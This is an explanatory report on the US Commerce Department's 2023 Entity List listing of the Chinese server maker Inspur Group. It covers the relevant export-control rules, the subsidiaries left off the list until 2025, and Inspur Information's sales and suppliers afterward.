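# The US Export Blacklisting of the Chinese Server Maker Inspur, March 2023

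## Inspur and US export controls before March 2023

On 2 March 2023 the US Commerce Department added Inspur Group, a Chinese technology company based in Jinan, to the Entity List. Companies need a government licence to supply most American goods and technology to the foreign parties on this list. Inspur Group is the parent of China's largest maker of servers, the computers that fill data centres. The department alleged that Inspur had acquired American goods in support of China's military modernisation. It listed only the parent company at first, then added six subsidiaries in March 2025, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US adds Chinese entities to export restrictions list, including Inspur units* (2025).

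### What Inspur made and what it bought

A server maker is mostly an integrator. It buys processors, memory and drives from specialist firms, designs the machine around them (circuit boards, power supply, cooling and the low-level software that starts the system), and delivers tested units, often in whole racks. An AI server also has several graphics processors, usually Nvidia's, which do the heavy computation for training and running AI models. Inspur even bought some of its motherboards from two Taiwanese firms, MiTAC Computing Technology and Wistron. DIGITIMES's *Supply chain braces for impact from Inspur blacklisting* put Inspur's expected share of MiTAC Computing's 2023 shipments at 61.6%.

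The processors were American, and they were the hardest part for Inspur to replace, because a board designed for one company's chip will not take another's. TechNode's *Intel resumes shipment to Chinese server maker Inspur* (2020), citing Inspur's 2019 annual report, put its purchases of Intel components at RMB 17.9 billion, about $2.5 billion, or 37.5% of the total. Nvidia was the second-largest supplier that year, with nearly 8% of purchases, according to Flanders-China's *Inspur and 27 other Chinese entities added to U.S. trade blacklist*, a summary of Hong Kong newspaper reporting. If both shares refer to the same total, the two American companies accounted for about 45% of Inspur's purchases. Inspur stopped disclosing its top suppliers after 2019, so there is no comparable figure for the year before the listing, when demand for Nvidia's chips was much higher.

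Inspur was the world's third-largest server supplier in the third quarter of 2022, according to data from the market research firm IDC cited by Karen Freifeld of Reuters in March 2023. Freifeld also reported that Inspur's publicly traded subsidiary had sales of nearly $10 billion in 2021. Inspur ranked higher in AI servers, though sources differ on its exact position. Flanders-China ranked it second in the world and cited Chinese analysts who credited it with over half of the domestic market. DIGITIMES ranked it first in the world, with over 20% of the market in the first half of 2021, based on IDC figures that Inspur had quoted in its annual report. Its customers included Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and China Mobile.

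Press reports tend to use "Inspur" for both Inspur Group, the parent company, and Inspur Electronic Information Industry Co. (Inspur Information), the Shenzhen-listed subsidiary that makes the servers. Freifeld, for example, gives the subsidiary's sales but the Group's market rank. Air Freight News reported, citing Chinese company registrations, that Inspur held 51% of a joint venture set up with Cisco's Hong Kong subsidiary in 2016 and 51% of a $145 million venture set up with IBM's Chinese investment arm in 2018.

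### Listing a buyer and controlling an item

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs US export controls on commercial goods and on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), cover goods, software and technology of American origin wherever they are, and some foreign products that contain American parts or depend on American technology. Most of these items can go to most buyers without a licence, but BIS has two main ways to require one.

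One way the US controls exports is by naming the buyer on the Entity List. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined where appropriate by the Treasury, decides who is listed. It needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a party has acted or may act against US national security or foreign policy interests. The committee can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. Exporters then need a licence to send the listed party whatever the entry covers, which is usually every item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), even a memory module or a network card. Most entries also carry a "presumption of denial", meaning officials will refuse an application unless the exporter shows good reason to grant it.

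The other way is to control the item, whoever is buying. In October 2022 BIS began to require a licence to export chips to China if they exceeded set levels of both computing performance and data-transfer speed between chips. The rule also covered computers containing those chips, so a server with Nvidia's A100, then a standard processor for training AI, needed a licence. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version for the Chinese market whose slower link between chips kept it below the limits, and it needed no licence. In the five months before its listing, Inspur, like other Chinese server makers, could not get the best American chips without a licence, but it could still buy the next best and ordinary server processors.

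Item-based controls don't cover goods below the threshold, and a listing covers only the legal names on it, which are easy to change or borrow. BIS had encountered this second problem with the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a Chinese military university that it listed in February 2015. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) records that NUDT had continued to procure goods under another name, at four addresses that were not on the list. With Huawei, the telecommunications company, BIS tried to prevent this by listing 68 affiliates alongside the parent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) explains that Huawei would otherwise seek to use them to evade the restrictions.

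### The listings of 2019

Some accounts date Inspur's blacklisting to June 2019. That is wrong. On 24 June 2019 BIS added five Chinese organisations to the Entity List because of their work on supercomputers:

- Sugon, a maker of servers and supercomputers
- Higon, a chip business that Sugon majority-owned
- Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit, a designer of server processors in which Higon held a majority
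- Chengdu Haiguang Microelectronics Technology, a chip producer in which Higon had a substantial stake
- the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which belonged to a research institute of the People's Liberation Army's General Staff

None of the five organisations is an Inspur company, and Inspur's name does not appear among their aliases. Sugon's entry lists nine aliases, all variants of Sugon, Dawning or Shuguang. BIS described Sugon, the Wuxi institute and NUDT as the three organisations leading China's effort to build an exascale computer, which can perform a billion billion calculations per second. It also noted that Sugon had publicly acknowledged military users of its machines. BIS required a licence for every item subject to the EAR for all five organisations, with a presumption of denial.

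Inspur does not appear in the other rules from that year either. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Federal Register Notices 2019* (2019), an index of everything the agency published that year, lists seven rules that added names to the Entity List.

| Published | Additions |
|---|---|
| 14 May | Twelve entities in China, Hong Kong, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates, among them a Chinese supplier of syntactic foam |
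| 21 May | Huawei and 68 affiliates |
| 24 June | Sugon, Higon, the two Chengdu Haiguang companies, the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute |
| 14 August | Seventeen entities, of which the four in mainland China were nuclear power companies and institutes |
| 21 August | 46 more Huawei affiliates |
| 9 October | Twenty police bodies in Xinjiang and eight Chinese technology companies |
| 13 November | 22 entities, none in China |

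The group listed in October 2019 comes closest to Inspur's line of business. It included the surveillance-camera maker Hikvision and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek. But the Bureau of Industry and Security listed them over the surveillance and mass detention of Uighurs and other Muslim minorities (*Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List*, 2019), grounds unrelated to the supercomputing case against Sugon.

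Sugon and Inspur are easy to confuse because they competed for the same customers. Jack Dongarra, an American computer scientist who helps compile the Top500 ranking of supercomputers, counted China's hundred fastest systems by maker in 2015 and found 34 from Sugon, 34 from Lenovo and 23 from Inspur.

### Inspur's part in the Tianhe supercomputers

Inspur built the Tianhe-2 supercomputer, also known as Milky Way-2, with NUDT. In June 2013 it became the fastest computer in the world at 33.86 petaflops (quadrillion operations per second), almost twice the speed of the American machine it displaced. Tsay (2013), in *The Tianhe-2 Supercomputer*, a University of California analysis, named NUDT and Inspur as the machine's manufacturers. Inspur had also worked on Tianhe-1A, the world's fastest in 2010, and on Sunway Bluelight, China's fourth-fastest in 2013.

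Accounts differ on how large Inspur's share of Tianhe-2 was. *Tianhe-2, the world's fastest supercomputer* (Wu 2015), written by an Inspur engineer, describes the machine as "Co-Developed by NUDT and Inspur". Intel, which sold the processors, had less reason to exaggerate Inspur's role. Its *Milky Way-2 Wins #1 Supercomputer in the World According to Top500.Org* credits NUDT with the design and development and mentions Inspur once, for delivering the first processor nodes in early April 2013, about eight weeks before the full system ran its benchmark. Both accounts are consistent with a division of labour in which NUDT designed the architecture and the network between the nodes, while Inspur built machines around Intel chips, as it did for its commercial customers.

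It is less clear whether this was military work. Intel presented Tianhe-2 as an open platform for research and education in southern China. Tsay thought NUDT's leading role suggested national-security uses, and cited reports that Tianhe-1A already served military purposes and intelligence analysis, but he presented this as an inference. He was more certain that the machine depended on foreign parts. Its computing power came from more than 32,000 Intel processors and 48,000 Intel coprocessors, while NUDT's own chips only ran the front end through which users submitted jobs.

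In February 2015, BIS listed NUDT for using American processors and boards in supercomputers that it believed supported simulations of nuclear explosions. Dongarra noted that the block on Intel technology also covered the national supercomputing centres in Guangzhou and Tianjin, which housed Tianhe-2 and Tianhe-1A. BIS did not list Inspur, which had supplied the nodes, in 2015 or 2019, and has not publicly explained either decision.

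### The Pentagon list and Intel's pause

The first US action to name Inspur was a Defense Department list of twenty companies that the department had identified as "Communist Chinese military companies" operating directly or indirectly in the United States. The department sent the list, which included Inspur Group, Huawei, Hikvision and Sugon, to Senator Tom Cotton on 24 June 2020, according to Steptoe's *US Department of Defense Publishes List of Communist Chinese Military Companies*. Congress had asked for such a list in a 1999 defence act and had given the president power to impose sanctions on the companies in it. The listing itself imposed no sanctions, but another law firm's alert, *Department of Defense Releases List of Companies Tied to Chinese Military* (2020), described it as opening the door to them.

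Intel reacted within a week by halting supplies to Inspur. It confirmed the halt to Caixin on 1 July and estimated that it would last about two weeks while Intel made adjustments to comply with US law (*Intel Halts Chip Supply to Leading Chinese Server-Maker*, 2020). Two days later supplies had resumed, a source at Inspur told Caixin (*Intel Resumes Chip Supplies to Leading Chinese Server-Maker*, 2020). Inspur Information's shares rose 4% that morning.

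The usual explanation for the quick resumption, given by the trade publication Data Center Dynamics in 2023, is that the Pentagon's list carried no sanctions and so did not prevent sales. This is legally correct and probably explains most of Intel's decision, but Intel never confirmed it. According to the South China Morning Post's *Intel resumes sales to Chinese server giant Inspur after suspension*, a spokeswoman spoke only of adjusting the supply chain to comply with US laws and did not say which ones. Inspur's largest supplier had cut it off because of a list with no legal force over exports, which gave the company a small preview of March 2023.

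### The investment ban

The Pentagon's list led to sanctions on buying shares, not chips. *Addressing the Threat From Securities Investments That Finance Communist Chinese Military Companies* (Trump, 2020) barred Americans from buying the publicly traded securities of the listed companies, by then 31 of them, from January 2021. The order's annex included Inspur Group. President Biden replaced the order in June 2021. Data Center Dynamics later summarized the result as Biden having banned Americans from investing in Inspur.

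The annex to Biden (2021), *Addressing the Threat From Securities Investments That Finance Certain Companies*, lists "INSPUR GROUP CO., LTD." but not Inspur Information, the company whose shares investors could buy in Shenzhen. For some other groups, including China Telecom and China Mobile, the annex lists both the parent and a traded subsidiary, so the drafters could have listed Inspur Information too. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers the order's investment ban, explains in its guidance, *Chinese Military Companies Sanctions*, that the ban covers a subsidiary only if the government has listed that subsidiary too. Many other US sanctions automatically cover a company once listed parties own half of it, but OFAC does not apply that rule here. The 2021 order as issued therefore did not stop Americans from buying shares in Inspur Information, which made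 the servers.

The ban also did not stop American companies from supplying that business. OFAC states that it does not prohibit buying or selling goods and services in dealings with the listed companies or their subsidiaries. Intel and Nvidia kept selling to Inspur until BIS acted in March 2023.

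## What the March 2023 listing said and what it restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 37 names, including Inspur Group, to the Entity List on 2 March 2023. It listed 28 of them under China, four under Pakistan, three under Burma and one each under Belarus, Russia and Taiwan. (The countries add up to 38 because a Nanjing refrigeration company appears under both China and Pakistan.) Inspur's entry in the rule, *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (BIS, 2023), consists of the name Inspur Group Co., Ltd., two aliases, "Inspur Group" and "IGL", and one address, No. 1036 Langchao Road in Jinan.

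### The stated reason

BIS dealt with Inspur in the same paragraph as five other Chinese organisations:

- 4Paradigm, an AI company
- Loongson, a designer of processors
- the National Research Center for Parallel Computer Engineering and Technology, in Wuxi
- the Qingdao National Laboratory of Marine Science and Technology
- the Wuxi Institute of Advanced Technology

In a single sentence covering all six, BIS said it listed them for obtaining or trying to obtain American goods that would help China modernise its armed forces. It named no product, supplier, date or military customer. BIS gave more detail in the same rule about two Suzhou companies called Centec, which it also accused of supporting military modernisation. It wrote that they had sought American goods for People's Liberation Army programmes and had supplied customers on the Entity List, and that one of them advertised military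 uses for its products.

Bloomberg's *U.S. Expands Crackdown on China With Export Ban on Inspur, BGI* (2023) reported the reason much as BIS had worded it. Other accounts were less precise. Radio Free Asia's *US blacklists 28 more Chinese firms* (2023) opened by describing the Chinese and Burmese companies as accused of supplying security equipment to the militaries of Iran and Myanmar and of promoting China's military modernisation. BIS never accused Inspur of selling to either country. The BIS press release probably added to the confusion by putting the military-modernisation cases and the companies accused of supplying Iran under one heading. BIS counted eighteen names under that heading, but the reasons given in the rule support only fourteen.

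The reason the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave for listing Inspur Group in 2023 does not mention supercomputers. BIS first publicly made the allegation about building military supercomputers in March 2025, when it listed six subsidiaries in *Additions to the Entity List* (2025). Giving that allegation as the reason for the 2023 listing is a more common mistake.

One clue, however, is that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) marked all six entries in the paragraph with "footnote 4", which extends the licence requirement to certain foreign-made goods. BIS had created this mark five months earlier, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), and immediately applied it to 28 Chinese organisations already on the list, including Sugon, NUDT and seven national supercomputing centres. It explained that many supercomputer parts based on American technology are made outside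 the United States, where ordinary export controls would not stop them.

BIS therefore probably had supercomputing in mind when it listed Inspur, and the parallel-computing centre in the same paragraph also suggests this. But the footnote alone doesn't prove it, because the first 28 organisations also included the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii, which BIS had originally listed over surveillance in Xinjiang.

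### How the committee decided

Commerce chairs the End-User Review Committee, the interdepartmental body that controls the list. A majority vote was enough to add Inspur, so no single department could have blocked the listing. BIS did not publish the vote.

The "specific and articulable facts" standard is broad because the facts may concern past conduct, present conduct or only a significant risk of future conduct. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, the part of the EAR that governs such listings, gives five illustrative examples of conduct that can justify one, ranging from support for terrorism to obstructing American officials who check how a buyer is using its goods. BIS did not tie Inspur to any of these examples.

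BIS needed facts to support the listing, but it did not have to publish them or hear from Inspur first. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these rules from the usual requirements of advance notice, public comment and a delay before they take effect. BIS filed the rule at 4:15 p.m. on 2 March, the day it took effect.

Outsiders therefore can't test the accusation. Inspur's publicly known work on Tianhe-2, a machine that BIS believed China was using for nuclear-weapons work, is one obvious possible basis for it. But BIS did not cite that work against Inspur in 2023, and the work would not explain the timing of the listing, since Inspur had delivered the processor nodes ten years earlier.

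### Washington's case and the Chinese replies

*Commerce Adds 37 to Entity List for Unsafeguarded Nuclear and Missile-Related Activities* (2023), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), quotes officials who argued for the listings as a group and did not mention Inspur. Alan Estevez, the under secretary who runs BIS, said the United States would not allow the "diversion of peaceful trade" in ways that weakened its security. Thea Rozman Kendler, the assistant secretary who signed the rule, described listing entities as a way to make sure that officials "can scrutinize their transactions".

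BIS had made a fuller argument in October 2022, when it wrote that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" deliberately removes barriers between civilian and defence industry, making it harder for a supplier to tell which goods will end up in military use. If that is right, an exporter's own checks on a large commercial buyer like Inspur aren't enough, and there is a case for having the government review each sale. But the argument would apply to almost any big Chinese technology company, so it doesn't explain why BIS chose Inspur.

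Beijing's reply was just as general. When the French news agency AFP asked about the listing of Inspur and of units of the genetics company BGI, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said Washington was again cracking down on Chinese companies "under false pretexts through unfair means", according to the ministry's English transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on March 3, 2023* (2023). She did not discuss what Inspur had bought or for whom. Radio Free Asia reported that she had called BGI and Inspur "legitimate and lawful" companies, but in the transcript those words describe the rights and interests of Chinese companies in general.

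China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and of "economic bullying", and promised "necessary measures" in response, according to Xinhua's *China urges US to cease unreasonable suppression of Chinese enterprises* (2023). *China accuses US of attacking companies after export curbs* (2023), an Associated Press report carried by News4Jax, reported no sign of retaliation and noted that Beijing had often made such statements without acting on them. In February, however, Beijing had restricted Lockheed Martin and a unit of Raytheon for supplying weapons to Taiwan.

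Inspur offered almost no public defence. It told Data Center Dynamics only that it was evaluating the sanctions, and it did not answer Reuters (Freifeld and Nellis, 2023, *Nvidia, AMD grapple with latest U.S. curbs on China’s Inspur*). Its server subsidiary told a Chinese reporter that it was still studying the matter and holding meetings about its supply chain, according to an article republished by the broker uSMART.

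BGI, listed in the same rule, objected publicly, while Inspur stayed silent. Global Times' *BGI ‘disagrees with’ US’ restrictions* (2023) quoted BGI's statement that misinformation may have influenced the decision. One of its subsidiaries was asking BIS for the specific reasons. Inspur's silence isn't evidence that the accusation was true, since a company hoping to keep its American suppliers had little to gain from a public dispute.

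### What the entry restricted

The entry requires a licence for all items subject to the EAR whenever Inspur Group is a party to the transaction, for example as the purchaser, an intermediate recipient or the end user. The requirement covers exports from the United States, re-exports from other countries and transfers within China. A distributor in Shanghai needs a licence to sell Inspur Group an American memory module from local stock.

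Exporters also can't supply Inspur under the EAR's licence exceptions, which are standing permissions to export without applying for a licence in routine cases such as replacing a faulty part. These exceptions are available for a listed company only if its entry allows them, and Inspur's entry allows none.

BIS reviews the applications under a presumption of denial. The same rule was more lenient toward the BGI units, for which BIS promised case-by-case review of items needed to detect or treat infectious disease. It was stricter toward three companies accused of supporting Russia's military, for which BIS set a policy of denial with exceptions only for food and medicine.

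It is hard to establish how often BIS grants licences despite its presumption of denial. Radio Free Asia wrote that it does so "rarely if ever". But the same article reported that days earlier Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had questioned Estevez about officials' decision to allow $23 billion in exports to blacklisted companies, which McCaul thought was wrong. At that hearing, Estevez testified that the government had approved 69.9% of licence applications involving China in the 2022 budget year, according to Zou (2023), in *The U.S. Adds 28 Chinese Firms to Trade Blacklist*. That figure covers all Chinese buyers, listed or not, so it is weak evidence of Inspur's chances. A listing is not an absolute ban, but suppliers could not rely on getting licences.

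Goods that were aboard a carrier to a port of export on 2 March, under an actual order, could still be shipped under the previous rules. BIS set no deadline for their arrival, whereas in 2025 it gave the subsidiaries' suppliers about 30 days. Goods still in a warehouse on 2 March needed a licence, even if they had already been ordered.

### Footnote 4 and foreign-made goods

An ordinary Entity List entry does not affect a foreign-made chip that falls outside the EAR. Footnote 4 brings many such chips inside. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item becomes subject to the EAR if it meets both of these conditions:

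1. **Product scope.** The item is the "direct product" of software or technology that is subject to the EAR and falls into one of 18 listed categories, covering electronics, computers, telecommunications and information security. Alternatively, it comes from a factory that is itself a direct product of American technology or software in those categories, or that has a "major component" which is.
2. **End-user scope.** There is "knowledge" that a footnote 4 company is a party to the transaction. Alternatively, there is knowledge that the item will go into, or help to make or develop, any part, component or equipment that such a company produces, buys or orders.

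A "major component" means any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. One essential machine built with the listed American technology can therefore bring a factory's output within the first condition. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Direct Product Rules Analysis Table* lists the foreign product under footnote 4 as "any item", so the output doesn't have to be advanced.

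The second condition can apply to companies that never deal with Inspur. If Inspur Group ordered motherboards from a Taiwanese manufacturer, a chip supplier that knew where the boards were going could need an American licence to sell its chips to that manufacturer.

A person familiar with the matter told Freifeld and Nellis that the restrictions might be comparable to Huawei's. Huawei's entry carries footnote 1, an older mark that works in much the same way as footnote 4. In the regulations at the end of 2024, footnote 4 was slightly stricter than footnote 1. Its technology list had two more categories, both for information security, and it did not allow the licence exceptions that remained available for foreign-made goods going to footnote 1 companies.

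### Three shipments to Inspur Group

Suppose that Inspur Group itself, and not one of its subsidiaries, ordered three products in mid-March 2023.

The first is an ordinary Intel server processor, made in the United States and well below the October 2022 limits on advanced chips. Two weeks earlier Intel could have shipped it to Inspur without a licence, but now it needed one and had to expect a refusal. This was the biggest change for American suppliers, because the listing covered everyday parts that the chip rules did not restrict. Nvidia's A800, a chip for the Chinese market that had not needed a licence, now faced the same restriction.

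The second is a simple controller chip for a motherboard, which a Taiwanese company designs and makes with American tools. It has no American parts and is far too weak to count as an advanced chip. Before the listing, the company needed no American licence to sell it to Inspur Group. An ordinary Entity List entry would not have changed that, but footnote 4 did, because the tools satisfy its first condition and Inspur's role as buyer satisfies its second. The Taiwanese company therefore had to apply to BIS for a licence and faced the same presumption of denial as Intel. It could still sell the chip to Centec without a licence, because BIS had listed Centec without footnote 4.

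For the third, an Nvidia A100, the listing changed very little. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) recounts that the US government had already sent Nvidia and its competitor AMD notices limiting some exports in late August 2022. Since October, selling the chip to any buyer in China had required a licence, and applications generally faced a presumption of denial. The October rules also had their own foreign-product rule, so they covered the A100 even though it was made in Taiwan.

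After 2 March, an A100 for Inspur Group needed a licence on two grounds. According to its *Entity List* page, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refuses an application if either of two applicable review policies requires denial. The more practical change was that Inspur Group lost the licence exceptions for replacement parts and software updates, which the October rules had kept for equipment that had reached China lawfully. The company could keep running an A100 it had bought lawfully in 2021, but Nvidia now needed a licence to replace the chip if it failed.

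## The unlisted subsidiaries and Inspur's business after 2023

BIS listed Inspur Group, but Inspur Information made the servers and bought the parts for them. Inspur Information stayed off the Entity List for two more years.

### Why the listing stopped at the parent

An Entity List entry covers only the company it names. Inspur Information was legally separate from Inspur Group, signed its own contracts and owned what it bought. Intel could sell it processors for servers it was building for Alibaba without a licence, because Inspur Group took no part in the transaction. BIS had listed Huawei's affiliates along with the parent, but it listed none of Inspur Group's.

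A supplier to the subsidiary still ran a risk, because the licence requirement also depends on who ends up with the goods. If Inspur Information had passed some of those processors to Inspur Group for its cloud business, Inspur Group would have been the end user and the sale would have required a licence. Intel could not protect itself by not asking, since the EAR treat awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it. Footnote 4 extended the same risk to suppliers of foreign-made chips.

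The two companies were also hard to tell apart. The Bureau of Industry and Security later recorded Inspur Group's listed address in Jinan for Inspur Information as well. On 28 March 2023, less than four weeks after the listing, Inspur Information's shareholders approved a new registered address elsewhere in the city, according to the company's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), which gives no reason for the change.

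### The promised fix

Executives from AMD and Nvidia faced questions about Inspur at an investor conference on 6 March 2023. AMD said it was seeking clarification of the rules, Freifeld and Nellis reported. The next day a Commerce Department spokesman told Reuters that the department "is reviewing Inspur Group Co's Entity List entry and will update it as appropriate".

White House and Commerce officials knew about the gap and were working to close it, people familiar with the matter told the Taipei Times. They thought revised rules might take several weeks. Until then, suppliers such as Nvidia and Cisco could deal with the subsidiaries without seeking government approval.

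Inspur Group directly owned shares in about 30 firms, according to Tianyancha, a Chinese company-registration database cited in the same article. The firms worked in fields from hardware and cloud computing to financial services and air transport, and some had dozens of units of their own. Three layers of companies separated Inspur from its joint venture with Cisco. This complexity may have delayed a complete listing of the subsidiaries, but BIS could have added Inspur Information, the obvious omission, with a single entry. It did so only in March 2025, in a rule that contains no explanation for the delay.

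Reuters could not establish in 2025 whether American companies had kept selling to the subsidiaries in the meantime. Nvidia declined to comment and AMD did not immediately respond, according to Reuters' *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units*.

Inspur Information's *2023 Annual Report*, published a year after its parent was blacklisted, suggests that supplies continued. The company named processors, hard disks and memory as its main materials. It wrote that China's server industry still had to import some materials and that supply was relatively stable. Its list of business risks included trade friction and geopolitics but not the blacklisting of Inspur Group.

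### Sales from 2022 to 2024

The table gives Inspur Information's results in billions of yuan. Most of the figures come from the company's annual reports, including its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). The 2026 figures come from Wen's *Second Quarter's 599% Growth Not Sustained* (2026).

| Period | Revenue | Net profit | Inventories at year end | Units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 69.6 | 2.09 | 15.0 | 1.58 million |
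| 2023 | 65.9 | 1.78 | 19.1 | 1.26 million |
| 2024 | 114.8 | 2.29 | 40.6 | 1.26 million |
| 2025 | 164.8 | 2.41 | 46.5 | 1.31 million |
| January–September 2026 | 129.3 | 3.93 | | |

Revenue fell 5% in 2023, entirely because of the first half. Inspur Information's half-year report (2023) shows revenue down 29% and net profit down 66%. In the second half, revenue was about 18% higher than a year earlier.

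The listing can explain only part of that bad start. First-quarter revenue was 46% lower than a year earlier, but the listing took effect with only a month of the quarter left. If sales are spread evenly over a quarter, losing all sales in March would have cut revenue by only a third. The recovery also began without any change in the rules. Cautious suppliers may have held back deliveries in the spring of 2023 while they took legal advice, but weak demand for ordinary servers would produce similar figures.

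Demand for AI is the best explanation for the growth that followed. Inspur Information sold almost the same number of units in 2024 as in 2023, yet its revenue rose by 74%. Average revenue per unit rose from about 52,000 yuan in 2023 to 91,000 in 2024 and 126,000 in 2025. Customers were buying much more expensive machines, as one would expect if they were switching to AI servers, which contain several costly graphics processors. Higher component prices may also have contributed. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of products, fell from 9.9% in 2023 to 4.8% in 2025, so most of the extra money went to suppliers.

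The 2023 listing placed no direct restriction on Inspur Information, but separate chip rules, which applied to every Chinese server maker, limited which chips it could put in its machines. BIS tightened those rules in October 2023 so that Nvidia's A800 needed a licence too. The company's revenue still grew, though nobody can know how much more it would have sold without either measure.

Chinese analysts credited Inspur with more than half of China's AI server market before the listing. It isn't clear whether the company kept that share, because there is no good figure for the period afterward. Inspur Information ranked itself second in the world and first in China for servers of all kinds in both 2023 and 2024, based on Gartner and IDC data, but it did not give a separate rank for AI servers in either year's report.

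Inspur Information's inventories more than doubled in 2024. The number of finished units in stock fell by 41% that year, so most of the increase was probably in parts and unfinished machines. The company may have been stockpiling before an expected listing, but it reported that advance payments from customers had risen from 1.9 billion yuan to 11.3 billion, so at least some of the stock was for orders it already had. Its purchases roughly doubled, to about 129 billion yuan, and its five largest suppliers accounted for 83% of them, up from 72% the year before.

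Overseas sales grew even faster, from 9.5 billion yuan in 2023 to 34.1 billion in 2024, or 30% of revenue. The company did not name the customers.

### The listings of 25 March 2025

BIS finally closed part of the gap on 25 March 2025 by listing six companies:

- Inspur Electronic Information Industry (Inspur Information)
- Inspur (Beijing) Electronic Information Industry
- Inspur Electronic Information (Hong Kong)
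- Inspur (HK) Electronics
- Inspur Software
- Inspur Taiwan

This time the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave a more specific reason. It alleged that the six subsidiaries had contributed to Inspur's development of supercomputers for military use, particularly by acquiring or trying to acquire American goods for projects of the "Chinese government and/or military". BIS still did not name any machine, purchase or customer, and the phrase "and/or" leaves open whether any given project belonged to the military.

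All six entries carry footnote 4 and cover every item subject to the EAR. BIS reviews licence applications for the subsidiaries under a policy of denial, which is stricter than the presumption of denial it applied to their parent, Inspur Group, in 2023. The rule left the parent's entry unchanged. BIS also set a policy of denial for four companies that it linked to exascale supercomputers and to Sugon. It applied the milder presumption of denial to two AI organisations in the same rule, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

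The new listings left out some large companies, including Jinan Dongfang Lianhe, a manufacturing subsidiary of Inspur Information with revenue of 43.7 billion yuan in 2024. That was seven times the revenue of the Beijing subsidiary that BIS did list, though some of Dongfang Lianhe's revenue may have come from sales within the group. The rule also omitted the subsidiaries that Inspur Information set up in Germany, Britain and France in 2024. This left the same gap one level down, between Inspur Information and its own unlisted subsidiaries.

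In its 2024 annual report, published four days later, Inspur Information wrote that the listing harmed its lawful rights and that it would contact the American authorities. It described the overall impact as controllable.

### Sales and suppliers after the 2025 listings

Inspur Information's revenue in the last three quarters of 2025 was 21% higher than in the same period of 2024. The company had started 2025 with 40.6 billion yuan of inventory, some of its subsidiaries could still buy under their own names, and it had begun to offer machines with Chinese AI chips. Its accounts do not show how much each of these helped.

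However, Inspur Information's main suppliers, which it does not name, changed a lot. In 2024 three suppliers each sold it more than 28 billion yuan of goods, but in 2025 only two sold it more than 11 billion. At least one of the three must therefore have lost over 60% of its business with Inspur Information. An American chip company cut off by the listing would fit this pattern, but so would a supplier that Inspur Information dropped for commercial reasons.

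Revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was about 1% lower than a year earlier. Chinese brokerage analysts Chen and Liu (2025), in *Inventories and Contract Liabilities Show Strong Downstream Demand*, attributed the fall mainly to the dispute over alleged security "backdoors" in Nvidia's H20, an AI chip made for the Chinese market. If they were right, the company's sales still depended on Nvidia's chips six months after BIS listed it.

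The evidence of a move to Chinese processors consists mostly of product launches. In 2025 Inspur Information introduced the SD200, an AI server that links 64 Chinese AI chips into one machine, and the HC1000, which combines large numbers of Chinese chips to run AI models cheaply. It also helped write a standard for interchangeable processor boards in ordinary servers, which lets customers switch between Intel-type processors and those based on the rival ARM design. But Inspur Information did not report how many of these machines it had sold or what share of its servers used Chinese chips.

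By late 2026 Chinese chips seem to have mattered more to Inspur's sales. *Inspur Information's Q3 Profit Doubles* (2026), published on the financial site CFi.CN, summarizes research by brokerage analysts who attributed short-term weakness to foreign chip policy and expected faster deliveries as the supply of Chinese AI chips recovered. This evidence is second-hand, and the analysts were recommending the shares.

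Export controls have little to do with the jump in profit in 2026. A brokerage note, *Inventories Support Improved Profitability* (2026), attributed higher first-quarter margins to the company's ample stock, which protected it from rising component prices. Revenue fell by 24% in that quarter, which the note attributed to the timing of deliveries. Wen reported that third-quarter profit was 43% higher than a year earlier but 58% lower than in the second quarter.

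### The Affiliates Rule

In September 2025 BIS tried to close the subsidiary gap for all listed companies with its Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed parties. As Egan, Fisch and colleagues explain in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, the test counts direct and indirect holdings and adds together the stakes of different listed owners. The rule also covers companies owned by parties on a separate list of military end users or under certain Treasury sanctions.

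Under the rule, an exporter would generally need a licence to supply a Chinese company that was 51% owned by Inspur Group, even if the company itself was not on the Entity List. Inspur reportedly held stakes of that size in its ventures with Cisco and IBM. The same would apply if one listed company owned 30% and another owned 25%, because their combined stake would be 55%.

But the rule would not have covered Inspur Information through its parent, because it measures ownership, not control. Inspur Group is the controlling shareholder, but at the end of 2025 it owned 32.12% of the company directly and another 0.39% through a wholly owned subsidiary, far below half. The next-largest holder had only 2.4%. The rule would also not have covered Aivres, an American company that is reportedly about one-third owned by Inspur.

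The rule was in force for six weeks, from 29 September to 10 November 2025. During that time, a temporary licence exempted some dealings, including those with certain joint ventures involving companies from the United States and allied countries. The United States then suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade deal in which China suspended its new rare earth export controls and related measures for the same period. The US suspension also covered affiliates of listed companies from countries other than China.

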